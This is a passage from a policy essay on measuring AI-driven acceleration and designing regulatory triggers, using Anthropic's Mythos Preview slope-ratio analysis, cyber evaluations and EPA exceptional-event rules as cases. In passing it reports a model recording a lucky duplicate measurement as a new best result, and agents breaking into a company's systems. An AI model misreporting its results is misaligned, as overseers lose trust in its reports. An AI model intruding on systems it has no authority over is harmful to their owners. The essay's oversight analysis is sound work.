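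These are good reasons to respond more strongly to automated research, but they don't justify ignoring other lasting speed-ups. Davidson thinks many of the same protections may be needed if progress accelerates for reasons unrelated to AI, though he doesn't pursue the point. His argument for speed limits supports this view. When models improve faster, companies have to repeat safety tests more often, they have less time to notice risks that nobody is testing for, and employees have less time to raise concerns. These problems are the same if the faster progress comes from chips. A company could therefore test more often after any lasting speed-up, but pause only if AI probably caused it.

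The causes are also difficult to separate. If AI tools let every engineer write code faster, Anthropic could call the result automated engineering, which counts, or general productivity, which doesn't. More compute also lets a company run more AI researchers and give them more experiments, so a speed-up can't be credited entirely to either compute or AI labor. Davidson recommends staff surveys and randomized trials in which some employees work with AI and others without it. These can show how much faster people complete particular tasks. But by Cotra's reasoning, even a ninefold gain in the speed of research labor might only triple the pace of algorithmic progress, so trial results are little help in estimating the overall pace unless the company also knows what else limits its research.

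The clause has already proved difficult to apply in one case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR, after an 11-week investigation, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate alone could not establish whether the pace had doubled. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, while Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

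Outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it too. That danger is real, but because of the redactions the public has to trust METR's judgment on the condition that most needs evidence from inside the company.

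The companies also keep the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Since April 2026, a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. A reviewer can disagree in public, as METR did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic does not have to act on such a disagreement. Under Davidson's rule, a company that had measured the speed-up would have to pause while the cause was still in dispute.

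## Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic first had to judge whether a single strong model meant a lasting speed-up when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model scored well above the company's earlier trend, and Anthropic limited access to it because of its hacking abilities. In the model's safety report, the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that it had not reached its threshold for a doubled pace of AI progress, but it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

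### The slope-ratio test

Anthropic used to rule out that a model had reached the threshold by giving it a set of automated research tasks, since a model that failed them could hardly speed up research much. Mythos Preview and the models just before it did so well on these tasks that the results could no longer rule this out. The company therefore began to look at the trend in its models' capabilities.

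Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from about 300 models, mostly in Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public data to the internal data, so scores on Anthropic's index are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

Anthropic based the trend only on its own models that had set a new record, each at its best-scoring setting. It fitted a line with one bend, placing the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope after the bend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. With the bend at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the bend at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the results ranged from just below the threshold to far above it, depending on where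 the bend was placed.

Anthropic regards the ratio mainly as a way to rule out a speed-up caused by AI. It argues that AI cannot be accelerating overall progress if that progress has not accelerated, but that if it has, the cause would still need to be found. This is reasonable if the test is sensitive enough to detect a real change and nothing else has slowed down. If compute growth slowed just as AI began to speed up research, the overall pace could look normal.

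### Why the range is so wide

Anthropic reportedly gave more detail in the system card for its next model, Opus 4.7. A line through Anthropic's eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of trend at that rate.

Suppose that the earlier models all lie on the old line, and that the later segment has to climb from that line to Mythos Preview. Let L be the model's lead in months and D the number of months since the bend. The company has then made D + L months' worth of progress in D months, so

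slope ratio = 1 + L/D

Placing the bend at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, gives a ratio of 1 + 5.1/2, or about 3.6. Placing it at Opus 4.5, 4.4 months before Mythos Preview, gives 2.2. The earlier bend also puts Opus 4.6 in the later segment, which lowers the ratio to about 1.9 if Opus 4.6 was on the old line. These results are fairly close to Anthropic's 4.3 and 1.86, which came from an earlier version of the scores. The large difference between the higher and lower ratios comes almost entirely from where the analyst puts the bend.

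The formula also shows how long the later segment should be. A level shift worth five months gives a ratio above 2 if the segment is shorter than five months, but only about 1.4 if it is a year long. If the pace has really doubled, the ratio is 2 for a segment of any length. A test for a doubling should therefore use a segment longer than the largest jump, in months of progress, that it is meant to exclude.

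Error in the score widens the range further. Anthropic estimates this error by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. In the June 2026 version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If the same margin applies to the model's lead, the lead was between 2.7 and 8.6 months, and the ratio with the bend placed at Opus 4.6 was between 2.4 and 5.3. The interval is wide partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model.

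Anthropic checked the result by removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also recalculated the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a change of trend when it came out. It reports that the ratio was relatively stable when it removed data, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. It was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the model's score. The evidence that scores bent upward is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio, and checks of this kind cannot make up for the lack of later models.

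The April scores also contained a mistake. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong one of two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that it fixed this in the Opus 4.7 card. The correction probably explains why the old slope fell from over 15 points a year to 13.6. Stretching a scale changes both slopes by the same factor, so the slope ratio and the lead in months stay the same. The mistake would have affected a trigger set at a fixed number of points a year.

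### Anthropic's four reasons

The slope ratio does not show what caused a speed-up, and under Anthropic's policy, a speed-up counts only if automated research plausibly explains it. The company gave four reasons for thinking this one didn't qualify.

Anthropic's most important argument was that people, not AI, had made the advances behind the model. It interviewed the staff involved, who confirmed that they had no significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the research is sensitive. External reviewers received more detail. Anthropic reports how the model did on the reviewers' tests, but not whether the reviewers agreed with its explanation.

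The interviews deserve some weight. As Todd notes, METR found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI raised their productivity, so staff seem unlikely to have understated its help. But people can more easily remember who had an idea than add up hundreds of small time savings. If AI had shortened many routine experiments, researchers could still truthfully say that the main advances were their own.

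Anthropic also argued that the ratio reflects past progress. Earlier models helped build Mythos Preview, so if AI caused the bend, it was those models and not the new one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that this reasoning seems backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up even more. The objection is convincing. Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling the company expects, and an AI-driven bend would have been a good reason to expect one.

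A third argument drew on a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be without AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Anthropic replied that progress also depends on compute. It estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain of roughly fortyfold, about ten times the survey's mean.

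Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, doubts the fortyfold figure. In its model, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the speed at which staff work and C is the compute available for experiments. If staff work four times as fast with the same compute, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which would grow no faster, so the overall pace would be about 1.75 times normal. Doubling it would take a 5.3-fold increase in the speed of work.

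The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible too. The table shows the results of Redwood's model for all three values.

| Labor exponent | Overall pace if staff work 4 times as fast | Speed of work needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

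Anthropic's fortyfold figure would require an exponent of about 0.25, which is below this whole range. With an exponent of 0.7, a real fourfold gain would already have more than doubled the pace.

Doubting the survey is an easier way to defend Anthropic's conclusion. The survey was an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and Anthropic later warned that quick answers to such a question shouldn't be expected to give reliable figures. Employees may also use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and finishing those faster does little for research. Redwood Research guessed that the benefit of AI was equivalent to doing all work about 1.55 times as fast, which in its model raises the overall pace by about 18%. It therefore accepted that the pace had not doubled. But if the staff's estimate had been right, Anthropic would have been much closer to its threshold than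 it said.

Anthropic's last reason was that early reports of Mythos Preview making major research contributions on its own had not held up. The contributions were real, but they were smaller than staff first thought, or different, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These corrections are a good reason to distrust excited first reports. But Anthropic acknowledges that it focused on positive claims, so its review was much more likely to lower its estimate of the model's contribution than to raise it.

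None of the four was the main factor in the decision. Anthropic relied most on its daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. In one session, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly with identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best result.

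Outside testers saw more promise. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the company's overall judgment after talking to employees and watching their work, and Anthropic concedes that the basis for it is hard to show outsiders.

### What the next models showed

Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. It announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and reportedly placed it about 1.0 point above the old line, or less than a month ahead of it. That looks like a return to trend, but Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the slope ratio calculation because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so set no record.

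The same thing happened with Opus 4.8. Anthropic scored it at 155.5 on a reduced set of 11 evaluations and left the ratio unchanged. On the same set, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3.

A test that uses only record-setting models cannot detect a return to the old trend line until that line reaches the record. For Mythos Preview, that would take about five months, until early September. Anthropic still plotted and discussed the other models, so its analysts could see where they fell, but an automatic trigger based on the ratio alone would have excluded them.

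Opus 4.7 was not a very good test of the trend. It was released too soon to have gained much from Mythos Preview's help, and it was probably a much smaller model.

Mythos 5, released in June, is a better comparison. The table shows how far above the old line each model was. The distances for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are rough because they are based on the assumption that the line kept rising by 13.6 points a year, and they combine scores from different versions of the index.

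| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Points above the old line | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 154.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | About 6 | 5 |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | About 5 | 4 |

Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview after nine weeks, almost exactly the gain that the old slope predicts. Anthropic concluded that its models were on the same trend line as before, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump". It argued that Mythos 5 should have been further above the line if Mythos Preview had been the start of a compounding acceleration.

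METR also tested Mythos 5, mainly on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and found the results consistent with a model roughly on trend. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do, and METR based its view partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

The scores do not rule out a doubled pace as clearly as Anthropic's argument suggests. If Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled from April, Mythos 5 would have scored about 163.6, which is inside the model's 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4. Nine weeks was too short to tell a level shift from a doubled pace.

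Opus 5 added a little evidence in July. If the pace had doubled, the score would have reached about 167 by then, which is near the top of Opus 5's interval of 158.0 to 167.3. That counts somewhat against a doubling, though Opus 5 may have scored lower because it was not a Mythos-class model. Opus 5 was also the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change of slope, but called the picture "not conclusive".

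Opus 5's score was the highest Anthropic had measured, but the company sensibly did not count it as a record, because its 0.8-point lead over Mythos 5 was not statistically distinguishable. Anthropic did count Mythos 5's score as a record, although its 2.4-point lead over Mythos Preview was also small compared with the error. A regulator using this test would have to decide in advance how large a lead makes a record.

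Anthropic also keeps internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, most of them unpublished. In June, it described the effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI, and in July as only "short of" one. In September, when it released Mythos 5.1, it again reported no sustained doubling.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy sets no minimum duration, so by requiring a "sustained" doubling, Anthropic in effect added a persistence rule. This is a reasonable precaution against flukes, but the company did not specify how long the doubling had to last, so outsiders could not tell when the condition would be met.

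Anthropic also published an index of research automation in September. By the company's count, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast the company is progressing. Redwood Research had warned in the spring that it is hard to convert the share of work done by AI into an estimate of speed-up.

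Suppose Claude took over tasks that had filled 26% of employees' time, and employees spent the saved time on their remaining work. They would get through that work 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. In Redwood Research's model, overall progress would then be about 12% faster. The real effect could be larger if Claude also does useful work that nobody had time for, or smaller if employees spend much of their time supervising it.

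### Explaining the jump

Todd thought the jump might have been a fluke, the result of an unusually large training run, or a sign that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. He also considered two explanations that would imply continued acceleration. Models might be learning general skills for long tasks, or AI might be making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

If Anthropic was catching up, its own trend could jump while the field's trend stayed the same. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale, and outside estimates of this kind put Mythos Preview at about 161, roughly on the field's existing trend. The conversion uses Anthropic's own data, so it is not an independent test. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and long tasks.

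Epoch AI's own results are better evidence. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards for general release. Fable 5's lead over Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models was 7.1 points larger than GPT-5's had been ten months earlier. Based on the difference between the slopes of Epoch's two trend lines, the expected increase was about 6.7 points. Progress therefore seems to have continued at the faster pace that began in 2024, without speeding up again.

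A large training run could explain why Mythos Preview was ahead while Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed on the earlier trend. Anthropic charged about five times as much for Mythos Preview, from which Todd infers that it was about five times larger. Zvi also credits the model's extra size in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. A company cannot keep increasing size at that rate every few months, so this explanation predicts a one-time level shift. It explains Opus 5 less well, unless Anthropic also made that model larger or used the Mythos models to help train it.

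METR's time horizons might have shown whether models were learning general skills for long tasks. AB Statistical Consulting used the close relationship between Anthropic's index and earlier METR results to predict that Mythos Preview would have a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours. It also predicted that METR would not be able to confirm this, because METR's tasks are too short. For tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, it predicted a time horizon of 5.5 hours, which METR could measure. But a prediction based on Anthropic's index is not independent evidence of a jump until someone tests it.

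The case for real acceleration became much stronger in the autumn, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025. A five-month level shift would not be enough to explain this, because it would raise the average pace over 12 months to only about 1.4 times normal. An average pace of 1.9 times normal for a year would put Anthropic about 11 months ahead of its old trend, roughly twice Mythos 5's lead in June. METR may not have measured progress in the same way as Anthropic's index, so this comparison is only approximate.

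Anthropic may still have been right in April. Mythos Preview may have been a level shift due to human research or a larger run, with AI speeding up progress only in later months. Or AI may already have been contributing more than the staff realized. Anthropic has withheld its April research details and redacted much of METR's evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

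## When a single model should trigger action by itself

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 while it was still unsure whether the model was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. It didn't need to know first, because the model's hacking abilities were just as dangerous either way.

### Why one model can be enough

A training run ends after a few months, but the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, remain. If other companies' next models fall back to the old trend line, an analyst can reasonably call the run an outlier. But the model is still as capable as before, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it.

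Copies of a model are also hard to take back. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model, and other people can remove its safeguards. A thief who copies unpublished weights creates the same problem, perhaps without the developer noticing.

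Other companies can also copy some of a strong model's abilities through distillation. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale" efforts to do this. Developers do something similar with their own models. For example, Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on synthetic data that other models generated.

A persistence rule would leave all these routes open while the regulator waited for more readings. Even acting when a model is released can be too late. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model. It first held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage its internal systems, a step it had never taken before.

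### What Mythos Preview could do

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them test how well a model can write exploits, programs that take advantage of a known software weakness. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

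In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI tested the model on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but Epoch AI notes that the version given to Anthropic's partners later completed it, also in three of ten attempts.

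These networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

The jump was also narrower than it first seemed. Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding weaknesses than in exploiting them. In curl, a heavily checked code library, the model found one minor flaw and reported four others that weren't real. Anthropic judged the model's risk from chemical and biological weapons to be similar to that of its earlier models. A level trigger should therefore name a particular ability and a test for it, so that a jump in one field doesn't bring in safeguards for all of them.

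Anthropic restricted access to the model even though it concluded that AI had not caused a lasting speed-up in its research. It gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and its terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. A company with less money or closer competitors could have released a similar model to everyone without breaking a policy like Anthropic's, which is a good reason to put a trigger for restricting a single model in writing.

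### How soon others catch up

When one model gains an exceptional ability, others soon match it. Epoch AI estimates that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap on Epoch's capability index was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

Epoch AI got the four-month figure by taking the best open model available on each day and finding the latest date on which the record-holding model was not significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older record-holder in at least 5% of random resamples of the test data. This test is generous to open models, and the average lag would be six months if their central score had to be higher than the record-holder's.

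The true lag is probably longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and developers of closed models sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months would actually be nearly eight.

For hacking, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, but only as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November on simulated attacks.

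AISI warns that these results do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview's jump. If open developers can copy the methods behind a jump, or distill the model, the usual lag of four to seven months might apply. If they stay on their old trend, they also have to make up the seven months by which Mythos Preview was ahead, for a total of 11 to 14 months. An open model of the same strength would therefore arrive between August 2026 and June 2027.

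The evidence from the autumn doesn't settle which is right. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That was around the time of Mythos Preview or slightly before, so the result doesn't show that an open model had caught up. But GLM-5.3 was already strong enough to be dangerous. In a controlled test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each.

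In November, the testing company Vals reported a smaller gap. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, an open DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives in two simulated attacks, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model available only to approved customers. In the harder simulation, the DeepSeek model scored 21 out of 31 and the OpenAI model scored 27. Two simulations are a small sample. The open model cost only $2 to $3 per attempt.

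Closed models also improved. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that by December, two versions of OpenAI's Astra had broken into a much better protected simulated network in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were present, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than intended.

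Restricting one model therefore gives defenders some months to prepare, and the companies with access to Mythos Preview seem to have used that time. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that increase probably came from extra spending on searches, since Anthropic provided up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might also have found many of the same flaws.

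### Why one model is not enough to restrict everyone

These arguments support restricting the dangerous model, but not pausing the whole field. A pause would leave that model in place. It would mainly restrict companies whose models were still on the old trend, and delay useful products and research from all of them.

A single measurement is also poor evidence about the field. The estimated range for Mythos Preview's lead in hacking starts at three months, no more than Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5.5. Some of the first tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that scored close to GPT-5.5, or were too easy to separate the two models, so an honest analyst could have reported either no jump or a large one within a few weeks.

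AISI had the same difficulty with its own trend estimate. In November 2025 it estimated that AI hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

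A rule that stopped the industry after any above-trend score would take effect often. It could have done so in April 2026, because of those hacking scores, and again in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's general index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe that score as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

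A single model's result can still justify measures that impose little burden, such as extra reporting, and the months after a jump are the best time to collect evidence on whether it will last.

### A two-speed design

A regulator can combine a level trigger for the model with a trend trigger that opens a review of the field. The level trigger has four steps:

1. Before training, a developer that expects to pass a compute threshold notifies the regulator and protects the weights against theft.
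2. Before staff use the model widely, the developer and an outside tester check it for specific dangerous abilities, such as completing a simulated attack on a company network.
3. If the model passes the danger mark on a test, limits on that ability start at once. The developer gives access only to vetted users, keeps the weights private, and needs approval to train other models on its outputs.
4. Every three months, the regulator checks whether the limits are still useful and relaxes them in stages, leaving the publication of the weights until last because nobody can reverse it.

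The abilities and pass marks should be public in advance. In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted individual models without publishing such a list first. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. Officials acted quickly, as a level trigger requires, but with few rules and little transparency, so developers could not easily tell what would lead to a restriction or end one.

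The trigger also has to cover open models before their developers release them, because a regulator can restrict very little once the weights are public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models did not appear to include open ones.

Release limits can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Limits that kept strong models from defenders as well as attackers could do more harm than good, so the design needs the vetted access in the third step.

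The trend trigger starts more slowly. When the measured pace passes its threshold, the regulator opens a six-month review. During the review, the leading developers confidentially report their training compute, their test scores and the share of their research that AI is doing. The regulator waits for comparable models from other companies, runs different tests on them and looks for the cause of the jump. It also prepares the field-wide measures so they can start without further delay.

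After six months, the regulator either confirms that the pace has changed, which starts the measures, or drops the matter. It can extend the review once, by up to six months, if too few comparable models have come out. Without this extension, developers could escape a decision by postponing their releases. The regulator should also be able to decide early if the evidence is overwhelming. Davidson's separate test for a sudden change, which relies on what a new model can do, could provide some of that evidence.

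Six months is a compromise. It gives other developers time to release at least some new models, and it is close to the usual lag of open models. Waiting a year would show the trend much more clearly, but by then any dangerous ability behind the jump could have spread widely.

### One large run from start to finish

In the opening example, the leading developers each use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, an amount that grows fourfold a year, and one of them trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the level trigger is 10^26 FLOP and the trend trigger fires when the compute record grows more than tenfold in a year. The table tracks the run, with month 0 as the end of training. The test results and decisions are invented.

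| Month | The model | The field |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | The developer notifies the regulator and secures the weights | No change |
| 0 | Tests show that the model can complete a simulated network attack, so access limits begin | The record is 40 times last year's, so a six-month review opens |
| 3 | The regulator keeps the limits because defenders are still fixing flaws | Other developers' new runs use about 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
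| 6 | The developer offers a version with safeguards to the public | Other developers' runs reach 10^26, exactly on the old trend, and the review closes |
| 12 | The weights are still private | Ordinary runs use 2 × 10^26, and no field-wide measures apply |

The training run was a one-off jump, so no other company had to stop work. Limits applied to the model from the first day and stayed in place after the review closed.

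If the whole field had moved up with the large run, the next comparable runs would have used about 10^27 FLOP at month 6, ten times the old trend. Even rough outside estimates would then be enough to rule out a one-off jump, but not to show whether the pace had changed. If the pace had doubled after the jump, to 16-fold a year, the runs would have reached 2 × 10^27 FLOP, only twice as much as after a level shift.

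That difference is within the error of outside estimates, so a regulator relying on them would have to extend the review. After a year, the two cases differ by a factor of four, at 2 × 10^27 and 8 × 10^27 FLOP. Confidential reports from developers remove most of the measurement error and could allow a decision at month 6, although real training runs also vary in size for ordinary business reasons.

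The original developer might keep training at the new scale while everyone else stays on the old trend. Field-wide measures would then restrict the wrong companies, so the regulator could continue the review for that developer alone. The level trigger would still apply to each of its new models.

The same steps work if the trend trigger uses capability scores. A developer can make a very capable model without an unusually large training run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The tests in the second step should therefore also apply to any model its developer expects to match the best existing ones, however much compute it uses.

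### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its main request, as Willison quotes it, was for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request doesn't include a measure of pace, a threshold or a minimum duration. Fortune calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

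The signatories were asking only for the means to slow down. Sam Altman took a similar position. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he talked with the White House about building pacing tools that would let the government slow development later if it needed to. It makes sense to build the tools first, because a trigger is useless if nobody can verify that developers have slowed down. But if governments wait until they need the tools before agreeing on a trigger, they will have to negotiate it during an emergency, while the leading company argues that its latest model is a fluke.

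Axios describes the tools as a response to AI advancing beyond human control, which would be a poor trigger because governments would want to act well before then. The letter itself, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is more helpful. The signatories write that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. A trigger based on this concern would measure the pace of progress across several developers and test whether automation caused any speedup. It would also need an official body with access to the companies' internal records, since the most useful evidence on the cause is the kind that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

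Dario Amodei signed the letter and went further in his September essay. A slowdown that begins immediately needs no trigger, but it needs a definition of the normal pace so that outsiders can tell whether companies have slowed. It also needs a condition for ending. If the slowdown ended once capability scores had stayed near an agreed line for a year, one exceptional model could restart the year-long wait for every company, so the condition should depend on several developers' results.

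The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November come closer to a working trigger because they are based on a specific measure, a model's perplexity. They would restrict a single model that was too far ahead, without requiring evidence that the field had sped up. To use them, governments would still have to agree on a common test text, a maximum score and extra tests for the abilities that perplexity misses.

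## Exemptions for one-off runs and the loopholes they open

Developers will sometimes ask a regulator to disregard a training run because it was unusual. An outlier exemption allows this in two very different ways. The regulator can leave the run out when it calculates the field's trend, or it can exempt the resulting model from duties such as safety testing.

### Excluding a run and exempting a model

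Analysts often exclude outliers from trend calculations, as Kumar and Manning did with DeepMind's Go-playing systems. If a regulator wrongly excludes a run, it may be late to notice a real speed-up. But it still has the figures, and it can add the run back once later runs are just as large.

Exempting the model is far more dangerous because the mistake may be permanent. If a thief copies the weights of a badly protected model, no later recalculation will get them back. The exemption would also tend to cover the wrong models, because an outlier run is much larger than the others and could well produce the most capable model in the world. In the example of the single 5 × 10^26 FLOP run, an exemption based on the run's size would have let the developer offer the model's hacking abilities to everyone on the first day.

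The good reasons to exempt some models from duties concern what those models can do. AlphaGo Zero, for example, used an enormous amount of compute for its time but could only play Go. A provider in the EU can likewise argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Saying that it doesn't plan to train another model of that size would not support that argument.

Whether a developer wants a large run exempted also depends on the rule. If a fast trend triggers a pause, leaving the run out makes the field look slower, which suits a company that wants to avoid the pause. If the threshold moves with the largest run, leaving the run out keeps the threshold low, so companies with smaller models would rather count it. A company could therefore call the same run exceptional under one rule and typical under the other, and the regulator should require it to classify the run the same way under both.

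### The US rule on exceptional events

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pollutants in outdoor air, and a state with an area over the limits often has to impose costly restrictions on local emissions. Since Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 2005, states have been able to ask EPA to disregard readings caused by "exceptional events", such as wildfires and dust storms.

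The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets the test. The event must affect air quality, and nobody could reasonably have controlled or prevented it. It must be either natural or a human activity that is unlikely to recur in the same place. Reliable data from government agencies must show a clear causal link between the event and the high reading, and EPA must decide through a public process whether the event qualifies. Stagnant air, hot weather and a lack of rain don't qualify, and neither does pollution from a source that broke the rules.

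On paper, excluding a reading under the Act doesn't exempt anyone from their duties. All the readings stay in a public database, and states must protect public health whatever the source of the pollution. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mitigation of Exceptional Events* requires a state that requests an exclusion to warn people promptly about bad air and explain how to reduce their exposure. But the restrictions on local industry depend on a calculation that omits the excluded readings, so excluding a few can also spare local polluters from those restrictions.

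The test has become easier to pass. Under a 2007 rule, a state had to show that pollution would not have exceeded the limit "but for" the event. States complained that this took too much time and labor. EPA's *Treatment of Data Influenced by Exceptional Events* (2016) replaced that rule and relies instead on the causal relationship between the event and the pollution (EPA, 2017). NRDC and Sierra Club (2016), two environmental groups, argued that dropping the "but for" requirement violated the Act.

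Suppose the limit is 70 and smoke raises a reading from 75 to 80. The reading would have been over the limit without the smoke, so the state would fail the "but for" test. It might still pass a test that requires only that the smoke clearly affected the reading.

In guidance on the 2007 rule, EPA also accepted that natural events could recur and still qualify, so they "do not necessarily have to be rare".

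### What the 2023 investigation found

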